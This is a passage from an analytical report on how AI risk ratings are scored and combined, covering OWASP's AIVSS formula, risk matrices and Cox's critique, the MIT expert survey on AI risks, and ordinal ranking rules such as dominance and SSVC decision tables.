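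Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also question the example. They work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, and compared the frameworks of twelve companies. They praise NVIDIA for dividing severity into parts and adding observability, but found it unclear how assessors arrive at ratings for duration, detectability and the other factors. They gave NVIDIA 0% for defining its method precisely. They also found no justification for the drop from 49 to 5, or for treating a remaining risk of 5 as acceptable. They would prefer a limit stated as a specific chance of a specific amount of harm, such as a number of deaths.

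SaferAI's own results need similar caution. Stelling and colleagues combine 65 weighted criteria into an overall percentage for each company, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Different weights could change the order of companies with similar scores. Their criticism of NVIDIA doesn't depend on the weights, because it concerns missing explanations.

### OWASP's scores for AI agents

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates security flaws in AI agents, which plan and act through software tools. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the security company Spektion listed it as current in mid-2026.

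The calculation begins with the flaw's CVSS score. Assessors then rate ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, its access to tools and its memory. Each feature gets 0 for "none", 0.5 for "partial" or 1 for "full". OWASP combines the numbers in two steps:

Added risk = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + added risk) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working example of an attack exists, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and those from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium.

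OWASP reasons that an agent's abilities can make an ordinary flaw much more dangerous. A flaw that exposes a database is serious in a passive reporting tool, but it could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret it and email the contents to a competitor. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but the agent's features add up to 6.5. The added risk is therefore 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which brings the final score to 7.1, or High.

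OWASP calls its scores ordinal and warns that the distance from 5 to 6 need not match the distance from 9 to 10. It says that 9.4 and 9.7 should count as equivalent, and it tells users not to average scores across findings because the result would have no meaningful interpretation. These warnings concern the final scores, but the formula that produces them adds up ten ratings, each with only three ordered levels.

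Suppose two agents have the same flaw, with a CVSS score of 5.0, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation. The first is rated "partial" on all ten features. For instance, it can act without approval only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks, and its tools are limited to an approved list. Its ratings add up to 5, so its score is 5 + 5 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 7.4, which is High. The second is rated "full" on four features and "none" on the other six. It can act in production systems without approval, use powerful tools, take instructions in ordinary language, and write and run its own code. Its ratings add up to 4, so its score is 6.9, which is Medium.

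If "partial" counted as 0.3 instead of 0.5, the first agent's score would fall to 6.5, and the second agent's would stay at 6.9. The order changes at 0.4, where each agent's ratings add up to 4. OWASP's descriptions of the levels help assessors choose between "partial" and "full", but they don't show that "partial" is half as dangerous as "full", or that half of one feature can make up for half of another.

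The value given to "partial" also affects OWASP's own examples. At 0.3, the assistant with the shifting goals would score 6.9 and drop from High to Medium. A failure that spreads between agents currently outranks a deepfake impersonation by 9.4 to 9.3, but with "partial" at 0.4 the impersonation would lead by 9.3 to 9.2. OWASP advises ignoring differences within a severity band, which would make this reversal harmless, but not the drop from High to Medium.

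The mitigation factor has a larger effect. Scores cannot exceed 10 before mitigation, and strong mitigation multiplies them by 0.67, which caps them at 6.7. A flaw with strong mitigation can therefore never be High, however severe the flaw or powerful the agent. If the factor were 0.70, the worst flaws would score 7.0 and count as High. OWASP says its designers chose 0.67 by consensus. It calls the figure provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

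Changing the formula can reverse a ranking even when the inputs stay the same. OWASP's 2025 formula averaged the CVSS score with the sum of the ten ratings, then multiplied the result by 0.97. A failure that spreads between agents (CVSS 7.1, ratings adding up to 7.5) scored 7.1. An attack through a compromised software library (CVSS 9.3, ratings adding up to 1) scored 5.0, because the low sum pulled the average down. With the same inputs, the 2026 formula gives the library attack 9.4 and the spreading failure 9.2. Before mitigation, the 2026 formula can only add to the CVSS score, so a low sum no longer reduces it.

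OWASP also changed the ratings. In the 2026 version, the library attack's ratings add up to 6.5 instead of 1, although the scenario is nearly the same. In 2025, OWASP treated the attack as a traditional software flaw that depends little on the agent. In 2026, it considered what the attacker could do with the agent afterwards. OWASP said in 2025 that it had adjusted the sums to align with a given ranking of the ten risks, so agreement between the 2025 scores and that ranking is not evidence that the formula works.

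### The same dispute in engineering and software security

Engineers were arguing about formulas like NVIDIA's long before anyone scored AI hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis, which dates back to the US military in the late 1940s, they list the ways a product could fail and commonly rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and give the failures with the highest numbers attention first. NVIDIA's likelihood, severity and observability closely resemble these three factors.

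In *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis*, John Bowles (2003) objected that because the ratings are ordinal, their products have no clear meaning. The 1,000 combinations of ratings also yield only 120 different products, which leaves large gaps in the scale. Very different failures can have the same product. Severity 10, occurrence 3 and detection 4 make 120, and so do severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10. The first failure could kill someone, while the second might be a rattle that inspectors rarely catch.

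In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook with a table. The table assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination of ratings, with the most emphasis on severity. It still contains judgements about which combinations matter most, but engineers can read those judgements directly and argue about them one at a time.

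Security researchers had a similar argument about CVSS. Version 3 of the standard turned each answer about a flaw into a number. An attack over a network counted as 0.85 and one that needed physical access as 0.2. The formula multiplied four such numbers to score how easily attackers could exploit the flaw, combined three others into an impact score, and for some flaws raised one term to the fifteenth power. In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued that the designers of CVSS had done arithmetic on ordered categories without justifying it. They also criticised organisations for using a severity score as if it measured risk. Researchers at the institute later proposed using decision trees instead. OWASP is now working on a version of CVSS for AI agents.

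Spring then helped to test the formula. In a draft report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that some of its features are neither intuitive nor justified in the CVSS specification. They had no ground truth about severity, so they compared the formula with the recorded opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. They looked for scoring systems that agreed completely with those opinions and measured how far the actual CVSS scores were from the closest ones. The average distance was 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, and the largest was 0.40, which is within the 0.5 that the specification allows.

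This is a good reply to part of the criticism. Arithmetic on ordinal codes can reproduce an expert ranking if the designers choose codes and a formula that fit it. The formula is then a compact record of the experts' opinions, and users don't need to believe that 0.85 and 0.2 are amounts of anything. If experts had ranked many scenarios like P and Q as wholes, a developer could fit a formula to those rankings in the same way.

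Mell and colleagues tested agreement with the maintainers, though, not whether the maintainers were right about which flaws do the most damage. A formula that matches expert opinion also doesn't fix inconsistent answers, which in Wunder and colleagues' study were a much larger problem than an average error of 0.13 points.

CVSS version 4.0 comes closer than earlier versions to recording judgements directly. As OWASP explains, experts judged groups of similar flaws and gave each group a score in a table. The calculator looks up the group's score and subtracts a little if a flaw is less severe than the worst in the group. AIVSS then subtracts the result from 10 and multiplies the difference by a fraction. The experts' judgements about which flaws are worse don't show that this difference is an amount that can be multiplied.

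### When crude sums beat expert judgement

The best defence of adding up ratings is the psychologist Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which compared people's predictions with weighted sums of the same information. A "proper" model uses weights fitted to past outcomes. An "improper" one uses weights from another source, such as intuition, or gives every variable the same weight after putting them on a common scale.

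One university's admissions committee rated applicants to a graduate psychology programme. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. An equal-weight sum of test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's college had a correlation of 0.48. Even random weights did better than the committee, averaging 0.39, as long as each variable counted in the right direction.

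Dawes's explanation was that experts are good at choosing which factors to consider but poor at combining them. They may weigh test scores heavily for one applicant and hardly at all for the next, whereas a sum gives the scores the same weight for everyone. Even if the AIVSS formula is arbitrary, a security team's unaided impressions might be worse. With the formula, the team at least has to consider the same ten features each time.

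Equal weights also need no data on past outcomes, which makes them attractive for new technologies. But Dawes needed the students' later results to show that the weights worked. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for only about 23% of the variation in those results. That is useful for choosing among hundreds of applicants, but it gives much less assurance about any single decision, and risk models often inform decisions about one AI system.

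Dawes also put the variables on a common scale by adjusting for how much each one varied, whereas AI frameworks usually add the raw codes. If assessors give nearly every scenario a 3 for response but use the whole range for uplift, uplift will largely determine the ranking, even though the two factors appear to have equal weight.

### Whether AI risk meets the conditions

A crude sum is likely to work if every factor pushes the outcome in one direction and the factors tend to rise and fall together. Confirming that it works requires comparing the sum with an outcome.

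Outcome data is starting to become available for common harms. 7ASecurity's *OWASP AI Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP's latest ranking of AI security risks is its first to use incident data as well as expert opinion. Excessive agency, where an AI system has more freedom to act than it needs, rose from sixth to third, and improper handling of a model's outputs fell from fifth to tenth. Incident records have gaps, but they could help a developer check whether flaws with higher scores lead to more incidents. There are too few outcomes from catastrophic risks for this check, but a developer could still compare a formula with expert rankings of whole scenarios, as Mell and colleagues did, or with the results of tests on part of the causal chain, such as attempts to get past the safeguards.

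Most AI frameworks meet the requirement about direction on paper, because their designers define a higher rating as worse. But some factors can raise risk in one way and lower it in another. AIVSS counts unpredictable behaviour as a risk. An agent that acts differently each time is harder to test, but it can also make an attack less dependable. In one of OWASP's examples, an employee plants false information in a database that an agent relies on. OWASP rates the agent only "partial" for unpredictability, and one of its reasons is that this kind of attack works reliably. That reliability lowers the score, although it should worry the agent's owner more.

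How often the coding can change the order depends on whether the factors move together. If scenarios that are bad on one factor are usually bad on the others, most comparisons look like (4,5,4) against (1,2,1), where one scenario is rated higher on every factor and every coding gives the same order. Some of the AIVSS features seem to follow this pattern. In OWASP's ten examples, the agent's opacity is "full" every time and its autonomy is "full" nine times. This makes the ranking less sensitive to the coding, though a feature with the same rating in every example also does little to distinguish them.

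Models that give attackers more uplift are likely to have stronger safeguards, because developers have most reason to strengthen safeguards on the models that could help attackers most. The EU code's risk tiers are based on the same idea. If developers do this well, their most capable models will have profiles like P's, with a high rating for uplift and low ratings for weakness of safeguards. Less capable models with ordinary safeguards will look more like Q. Whether a developer's most capable models rank above the rest would then often depend on the choice of codes and formula.

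## What risk matrices and severity bands lose

Many organisations skip the formula and look up the result in a grid called a risk matrix. Each row is a level of likelihood, each column is a level of severity, and each cell has a colour that tells people how urgently to respond. An assessor picks a row and a column and reads off the colour. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces one from the US Army:

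| | Negligible | Marginal | Serious | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 2.6 yellow | 3.2 orange | 3.8 red | 4.4 red |
| Highly likely | 2.2 green | 2.8 yellow | 3.4 orange | 4.0 red |
| Likely | 1.8 green | 2.4 yellow | 3.0 orange | 3.6 orange |
| Unlikely | 1.4 green | 2.0 green | 2.6 yellow | 3.2 orange |
| Almost never | 1.0 green | 1.6 green | 2.2 green | 2.8 yellow |

The colours still come from a formula. Each score is 0.4 times the row number (1 to 5) plus 0.6 times the column number (1 to 4). Wall describes the scores as products, but the printed figures fit a sum. Wall found no stated reason for the row and column numbers or the weights. The grid therefore has the same weakness as other arithmetic on ratings, and it also discards information because scores from 3.0 to 3.6 all become orange.

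### A grid that puts two hazards in the wrong order

To check the Army's colours against real losses, we would need to know what "likely" and "serious" mean in numbers. We can do that kind of check on a smaller, invented grid with numerical boundaries. Its rows separate annual probabilities below 50% from those of 50% or more, and its columns separate losses below $50 million from losses between $50 million and $100 million. A hazard is Low if its probability and loss are both in the lower range, High if both are in the upper range, and Medium otherwise.

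Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to handle claims. There is a 40% chance that the system will make mistaken payouts costing $35 million, and a 10% chance that criminals will use it to steal customer data, costing $65 million. The expected loss is $14 million for the payouts (40% of $35 million) and $6.5 million for the theft (10% of $65 million). But the grid rates the payouts Low and the theft Medium, so an insurer following it would deal with the smaller risk first.

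Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells a similar case about fuel leaks, using a grid from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, although the first happens 840 times as often. The larger spill gets the worse severity rating, so the grid rates its risk High and the smaller spill's risk Medium. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much fuel.

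### Cox's conditions

The fuel example comes from Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the best-known critique of these grids. Cox asked what a grid would need for its colours to agree with expected loss, and proposed three conditions:

- Weak consistency: every hazard in the top colour has a larger expected loss than every hazard in the bottom colour.
- Betweenness: a small increase in probability and loss cannot move a hazard straight from the bottom colour to the top one.
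- Consistent colouring: hazards with the same expected loss get the same colour, as nearly as rectangular cells allow.

Weak consistency rules out any matrix in which a red cell shares an edge with a green one. Suppose both cells cover probabilities from 20% to 40%, with the green cell covering losses below $50 million and the red cell covering losses above that. A 39% chance of losing $49 million would then be green, with an expected loss of $19 million, while a 21% chance of losing $51 million would be red, with an expected loss of $11 million. Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the bottom row if that row includes probabilities close to zero, because expected losses there can be arbitrarily small. The Army's grid avoids both mistakes.

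The insurer's grid meets weak consistency too, since expected losses are always below $25 million in the Low cell and at least $25 million in the High cell. It still misranks the payouts and the theft, because weak consistency doesn't restrict Medium. Medium hazards can have expected losses anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $50 million, so they overlap with both Low and High. The grid also fails betweenness, because a hazard that goes from a 49% chance of losing $49 million to a 51% chance of losing $51 million jumps from Low to High, although its expected loss rises by only $2 million.

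The insurer's colours can order two hazards with certainty only when one is Low and the other is High. If hazards were spread evenly over the grid, that would be true of one pair in eight. Larger grids have more cells, but also more neighbouring cells whose expected losses overlap. Cox reports that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, for example less than 10%.

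### Frequent mild harms and rare severe ones

A grid does worst when the more likely hazards are also the less severe ones. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's demonstration, which uses a two-by-two grid and hazards whose frequency falls steadily as severity rises. In the insurer's case, suppose the probability in per cent and the loss in millions of dollars always add up to 75, as they do for the payouts (40% and $35 million) and the theft (10% and $65 million).

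On this line, Low hazards have expected losses between $12.5 million and about $14.1 million, and Medium hazards have expected losses of $12.5 million or less. The grid therefore puts every pair of hazards with different colours in the wrong order. If the hazards are evenly spaced along the line, a third are Low and two-thirds are Medium, so four pairs in nine have different colours. An insurer who ranked each pair by colour, and tossed a coin when the colours matched, would be right about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin every time.

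The same grid would do much better if likelier hazards were also more severe. If the numbers for likelihood and severity were equal for every hazard, the grid would rate each hazard Low or High, and every High hazard would have a larger expected loss than every Low one. But Vatanpour and colleagues expect the opposite pattern, in which more severe hazards are less likely, to be common, because organisations work hardest to make their most serious hazards rare. AI developers would produce the same pattern if they put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models.

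### Tests with real hazards and real readers

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would mean that more frequent infections were always milder. They placed the infections on a grid with tenfold frequency bands, then compared the colours with frequency multiplied by severity.

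The Low band covered a thousandfold range, from 0.003 to 3. But the bands did not put any real infections in the wrong order. The Epstein–Barr virus, for example, was Medium with a value of 90, well above anything in the Low band. Misranking occurred only when the researchers added four artificial hazards to fill gaps in the data. Two of these were Medium with values of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with a value of 3 was Low.

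This suggests that Cox's worst case is possible but may be less common in practice than the theory implies. One study of 12 infections isn't enough to show how common it is, and the comparison depended on judgement. The researchers gave the severity levels values from 10 to 100,000, so HIV counted as 10,000 times as severe as the mildest infections. Different severity values would have changed the numbers they compared with the colours.

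People can misread even a sound grid. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised online experiments with about 2,700 people. Grids did not always help people understand risks better than plain text. When the levels were unevenly spaced, people understood the grid better if its labels showed the uneven spacing than if the levels were numbered 1, 2, 3. A reader who sees evenly numbered columns may reasonably assume that the harms are evenly spaced.

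### The case for keeping the grid

In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) defends them as a way to get people talking and to sort a long list quickly. Talbot, who also promotes risk-assessment software in the article, argues that no tool can order every pair of hazards correctly. Talbot adds that managers need to deal with any risk among the ten most serious, so it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth.

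In Talbot's example, assessors consider the risk that someone slips on water from a leaking pipe in an office kitchen. They first call it unlikely, then find from incident reports that it has happened more than seven times in ten years. They also realise that even a minor injury would lead to an internal review. The rating rises only from Very Low to Low, but the discussion has corrected two mistakes. The office should probably call a plumber whatever the rating, because the repair is cheap. The matrix leaves out the cost of a remedy, which is one reason Cox argues that its categories cannot guide spending.

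This is a good defence of grids for starting a discussion, and a fair reply to the complaint that they can't separate similar risks. It is less convincing when the grid ranks risks in the wrong order. A Low rating might keep the insurer's mistaken payouts off the list altogether, rather than just move them from third to fourth. Talbot also says that adding and multiplying the two ratings give the same practical priorities, but the results can differ, as they did for P and Q.

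A defender of the grid could instead question whether expected loss is the right standard. If a loss of $65 million would bankrupt the insurer and a loss of $35 million would not, ranking the data theft first is sensible. Wall argues that risk depends on how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome, and that colours chosen without asking about those preferences are meaningless. On that view, the grid may have given this insurer the right order, but only by luck, because an insurer that could absorb either loss would get the same colours.

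### Tying each band to numbers

Defenders and critics agree that vague levels make risk matrices worse. The usual fix is to define each level by a range of quantities and calculate the colour of each cell from them. Vatanpour and colleagues describe such a scheme for drinking water in Alberta, Canada. It gives each level of frequency and consequence a number, then multiplies the two numbers to place a hazard on the grid.

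If the likelihood and severity scales both use tenfold bands, each cell still covers a hundredfold range of expected losses. Moving up one level on either scale multiplies both ends of that range by ten, so the new range overlaps the old one, but moving up two levels removes the overlap. If an assessor adds the level numbers for likelihood and severity, any two hazards whose totals differ by at least two are therefore certain to be in the right order, provided the ratings are correct.

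Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply numerical bands to AI. They adapt a method of risk modelling that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. The researchers think precise probabilities are out of reach for unprecedented AI harms, so they ask for bands. Each likelihood level is ten times the one below. The severity levels start at these numbers of deaths:

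| Severity level | Name | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 |
| 3 | Severe | 700 |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | About 500 million |

The thresholds come from multiplying successive numbers in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. Before rounding, the first threshold above one death is 21, the next is 21 × 34 = 714, and the next is 714 × 55 = 39,270. Continuing this way puts the top level at about 503 million deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues chose growing steps because harm from AI can cascade through society. They then matched other harms, such as financial damage and lost jobs, to the same levels.

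A step up in severity therefore counts for more than a step up in likelihood. A 1% chance of 700 deaths means 7 expected deaths, while a 0.1% chance of 40,000 deaths means 40. Adding the level numbers would give these two risks the same score. Readers can catch that mistake because the thresholds are published, but they couldn't if the levels were only called "severe" and "devastating".

The bands are still wide. If a scenario has a probability between 1% and 10% and would kill between 700 and 40,000 people, the expected number of deaths is between 7 and 4,000. For a scenario one level less likely and one level more severe, it is between 40 and 35,000. An assessor can't tell which is worse from the bands alone, but can see how much is uncertain, which a colour would have hidden.

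### The MIT survey of 24 risks

Choosing one severity level also hides that a risk could turn out either mild or disastrous. Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) avoided this in their survey by having experts give a probability to every level. According to MIT FutureTech, the question was how likely a given risk was to cause each level of harm between 2025 and 2030. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the most severe.

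The 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. About 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies. Each needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance to qualify. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

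If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These five had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
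| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The experts also considered a future with practical, cost-effective safety measures. They still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and gave five risks more than 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. They thought that AI users and the public were the most vulnerable, and that developers of general-purpose AI and those who govern it were the most responsible for acting.

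These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. The top level includes losses of $100 billion, so a harm costing $20 billion a year would reach it if the losses were added up over five years. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments where the probabilities were only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but in one of those a catastrophe meant 800 million deaths. The 18 risks at 10% or more also don't imply that disaster is nearly certain. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and their percentages can't simply be combined to get it, because one catastrophe could make others more likely.

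### What averaging the levels hides

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates mean severity by numbering the levels from 1 to 5, multiplying each number by its probability and adding the results. Catastrophic harm therefore counts as only two steps worse than substantial harm, which starts at a single casualty. Moving one percentage point of probability from substantial to catastrophic raises the mean by 0.02, the same as moving two points from negligible to minor, which is the difference between scrapes and more serious but non-fatal injuries.

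The first row below is the example on MIT FutureTech's page. The second is an invented risk with the same mean.

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's example | 20% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 2.55 |
| Invented risk | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 25% | 2.55 |

The invented risk is five times as likely to cause a catastrophe. Using the smallest number of deaths in each level's definition gives about 50,000 expected deaths for MIT's example and about 250,000 for the invented risk. Nearly all of these deaths come from the top level, which contributes only 0.25 of the 2.55 points in MIT's example.

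MIT also publishes a chart that plots mean severity against the chance of substantial or worse harm. That chance is 50% for MIT's example and 40% for the invented risk, so the invented risk would appear directly below MIT's example and look less serious. The chart resembles a risk matrix, but its axes are not separate measurements because mean severity already includes likelihood. MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* nonetheless describes points further up and to the right as both more severe and more likely.

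The survey's mean severity scores also hide large differences in the chance of a catastrophe. False information scores only 0.05 points below dangerous capabilities on mean severity, but its chance of causing a catastrophe is two-fifths lower. Safety measures lowered the mean for every risk by about half a point or less, but for competitive dynamics they cut the chance of a catastrophe from about 17% to 7%.

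Keeping the full distribution avoids this loss. The chance of severe or worse harm is 20% in MIT's example and 30% for the invented risk, however the levels are numbered. Readers can give priority to MIT's example if they are most concerned about any substantial harm, or to the invented risk if they are most concerned about catastrophe. If one risk had a higher chance of reaching every level, it would also have a higher mean under any numbering that kept the levels in order.

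The published distributions are averages over experts, so they still don't show how much the experts disagreed. A 20% chance of catastrophe could mean that every expert said 20%, or that a fifth said 100% and the rest said 0%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, the part of the distribution that matters most for expected harm.

### What the EU code accepts

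The EU's Code of Practice accepts scores, matrices and probability distributions, so developers can keep or discard most of this information. They can also use another adequate format, and can give the estimate in words, numbers or both. Besides single labels, the code's examples include a matrix entry that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and another that combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

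A regulator can calculate an expected loss only from the ranges. A 10% to 20% chance of €50 million to €100 million in damage means an expected loss of €5 million to €20 million, which the regulator can compare with another developer's estimate. If one developer reports an "unlikely" risk of "high" severity and another reports a "likely" risk of "moderate" severity, the regulator cannot tell which risk is larger, even though the code accepts ratings in this form.

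## Combining ratings by order alone

A regulator who receives ratings in words can still rank some pairs of risks. If two developers use the words in the same way, a "likely" risk of "high" severity reported by one is worse than an "unlikely" risk of "moderate" severity reported by the other. The regulator doesn't need to convert the words to numbers, because the first risk is rated higher on both likelihood and severity. Several rules for combining ratings also use only the order of the levels. They involve no adding or multiplying, so nobody has to choose numeric codes for the levels.

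### Dominance and incomplete rankings

The most cautious of these rules is to rank two risks only when one dominates the other. The rule assumes that a higher rating makes a risk worse, whatever its other ratings are, and that assessors drew the boundaries between levels in the same places for both risks. It doesn't assume that a 3 for uplift is as bad as a 3 for response.

Dominance puts P and Q above S but doesn't rank P against Q. A fourth scenario, T, shows what P would become if its safeguards and response weakened to Q's level. In the diagram, each line joins a scenario to a worse one above it:

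```
          T (5,3,3)
          /       \
   P (5,2,2)   Q (3,3,3)
          \       /
          S (2,2,1)
```

Mathematicians call this a partial order because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. P and Q are unranked, which is different from being tied. If they were tied, reducing P's uplift from 5 to 4 would make Q the worse scenario, but (4,2,2) and (3,3,3) are still unranked. Adding the ratings produces a tie only by assuming that P's extra uplift exactly cancels its better safeguards and response. Nothing in the ratings supports that assumption, so the accurate ranking leaves the pair unranked.

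An incomplete ranking can be enough to make a decision. Someone with money to address two of P, Q and S should choose P and Q, without having to compare the two. If they only have money for one, they can still rule out S.

Dominance settles a smaller share of pairs as the number of factors grows, falling from 42% for the three factors here to about 3.5% for ten factors of three levels, as in OWASP's AIVSS. Where two risks have equal ratings on a factor, a single mistake can also undo dominance. P and S both have a 2 for weakness of safeguards, so if S should have had a 3, P no longer dominates it. Q would still dominate S after any single mistake of one level, because it has a higher rating on every factor. No rule can correct for a factor that the model leaves out. If thousands of people would attempt S and almost nobody would attempt P, S could cause more harm even though P dominates it.

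### The highest level and the median

A team that wants a result for every scenario can take each scenario's highest rating or its median, which is the middle rating when the ratings are in order.

| Scenario | Ratings | Highest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5, 2, 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Q | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 |

P ranks first by the highest rating, and Q ranks first by the median. Renumbering the levels doesn't change either result, as long as every factor gets the same new numbers. But the order of P and Q now depends on the choice of rule, as it depended before on the choice of codes.

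Both rules also assume that a given level is equally serious on every factor. If the assessors judged a 5 for uplift to be only as serious as a 2 for safeguards or response, P's highest level would be 2, and Q would rank first under either rule.

The median is a poor choice wherever a single bad factor could cause serious harm, because the median of three ratings doesn't depend on how extreme the worst one is. It therefore gives P and S the same result, although P dominates S. With an even number of factors there are two middle ratings, and averaging them would reintroduce arithmetic, so the team has to decide in advance whether to use the upper or the lower one.

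Using the highest rating has the opposite weakness, because (5,1,1) and (5,5,5) get the same result. Comparing their second-highest ratings would separate them. A developer also gets no credit for improving anything except the worst factor, and one unusually harsh assessor can determine the result.

Neither rule reflects the causal story, in which an attacker needs both help from the model and a way past its safeguards. A team could account for this by taking the lower of those two ratings, reasoning that the scarcer condition limits the attack. This gives P a 2 and Q a 3, but it also assumes that the same rating represents the same level on both scales.

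### NVIDIA's preliminary assessment

NVIDIA uses the highest-level rule to decide how closely to examine each product, before anyone applies its formula for hazards. Simkin and colleagues describe three criteria, each with levels from MR1 to MR5 ("MR" stands for model risk). The product's overall level is the highest of the three. Some of their examples are:

| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
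|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, or no intended industry | Object detection | Answers requests only |
| MR2 | Education, financial services | Text generation | Deterministic agent |
| MR3 | Healthcare, transportation | Molecule discovery | Non-deterministic agent |
| MR4 | Defense and security | Biometric identification | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
| MR5 | None listed | Wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval |

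At MR5, an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve a detailed risk assessment. At MR4, the head of the business unit approves it. At MR3, engineers document their safety measures and test results and review them periodically. At the two lowest levels, they only document test results.

For example, a general-purpose model that answers requests and has no intended industry gets a 1 for use, a 5 for capabilities and a 1 for autonomy. Using the highest rating sends it to the committee. The median is 1 and the average is 2.3, so using either could let one of the most capable models through with the least scrutiny.

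The same rule would also refer to the committee a camera system that monitors a shop's stock and acts without approval, because its autonomy alone puts it at MR5. That may be excessive, but at this stage a false alarm only takes some of the committee's time. The rule is less useful for deciding which of the two products to examine first, since both are MR5.

Simkin and colleagues don't explain why a defense product belongs at the same level as biometric identification, though the rule depends on that match. They acknowledge that a simplified method has known reliability problems, but consider these criteria a better guide to risk than the amount of computing power behind a model. Ordinary safety measures don't lower a product's level, but restricting its use can, for example if engineers test a model in a well-defined setting and then use technical controls to prevent its use anywhere else.

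### Decision tables and SSVC

A decision table gives an action for each combination of ratings. The best-developed example in security is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which helps organisations decide how urgently to fix software flaws. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. Researchers at the institute had previously criticised the CVSS formula. OWASP plans to pair its AIVSS scores with SSVC.

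In the guide to its own version, CISA (2022) asks four questions about a flaw:

- Exploitation: is there no sign of attacks, a public demonstration of how to attack, or active use by attackers?
- Automatable: can attackers reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Technical impact: does an attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
- Mission and well-being: is the effect on essential services and on people low, medium or high?

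The answer to the last question comes from a small table that combines how much essential services depend on the software with how badly people could suffer. The answer is "high" if the software is essential or the harm is irreversible.

The answers lead to one of four actions. "Track" means fixing the flaw within the usual update schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" involves supervisors and a faster fix. "Act" involves the organisation's leaders and a fix as soon as possible. There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations of answers, of which 18 lead to Track, 4 to Track*, 10 to Attend and 4 to Act. These are the nine for flaws that give total control but that attackers cannot automate:

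| Exploitation | Low effect | Medium effect | High effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Track | Track | Track* |
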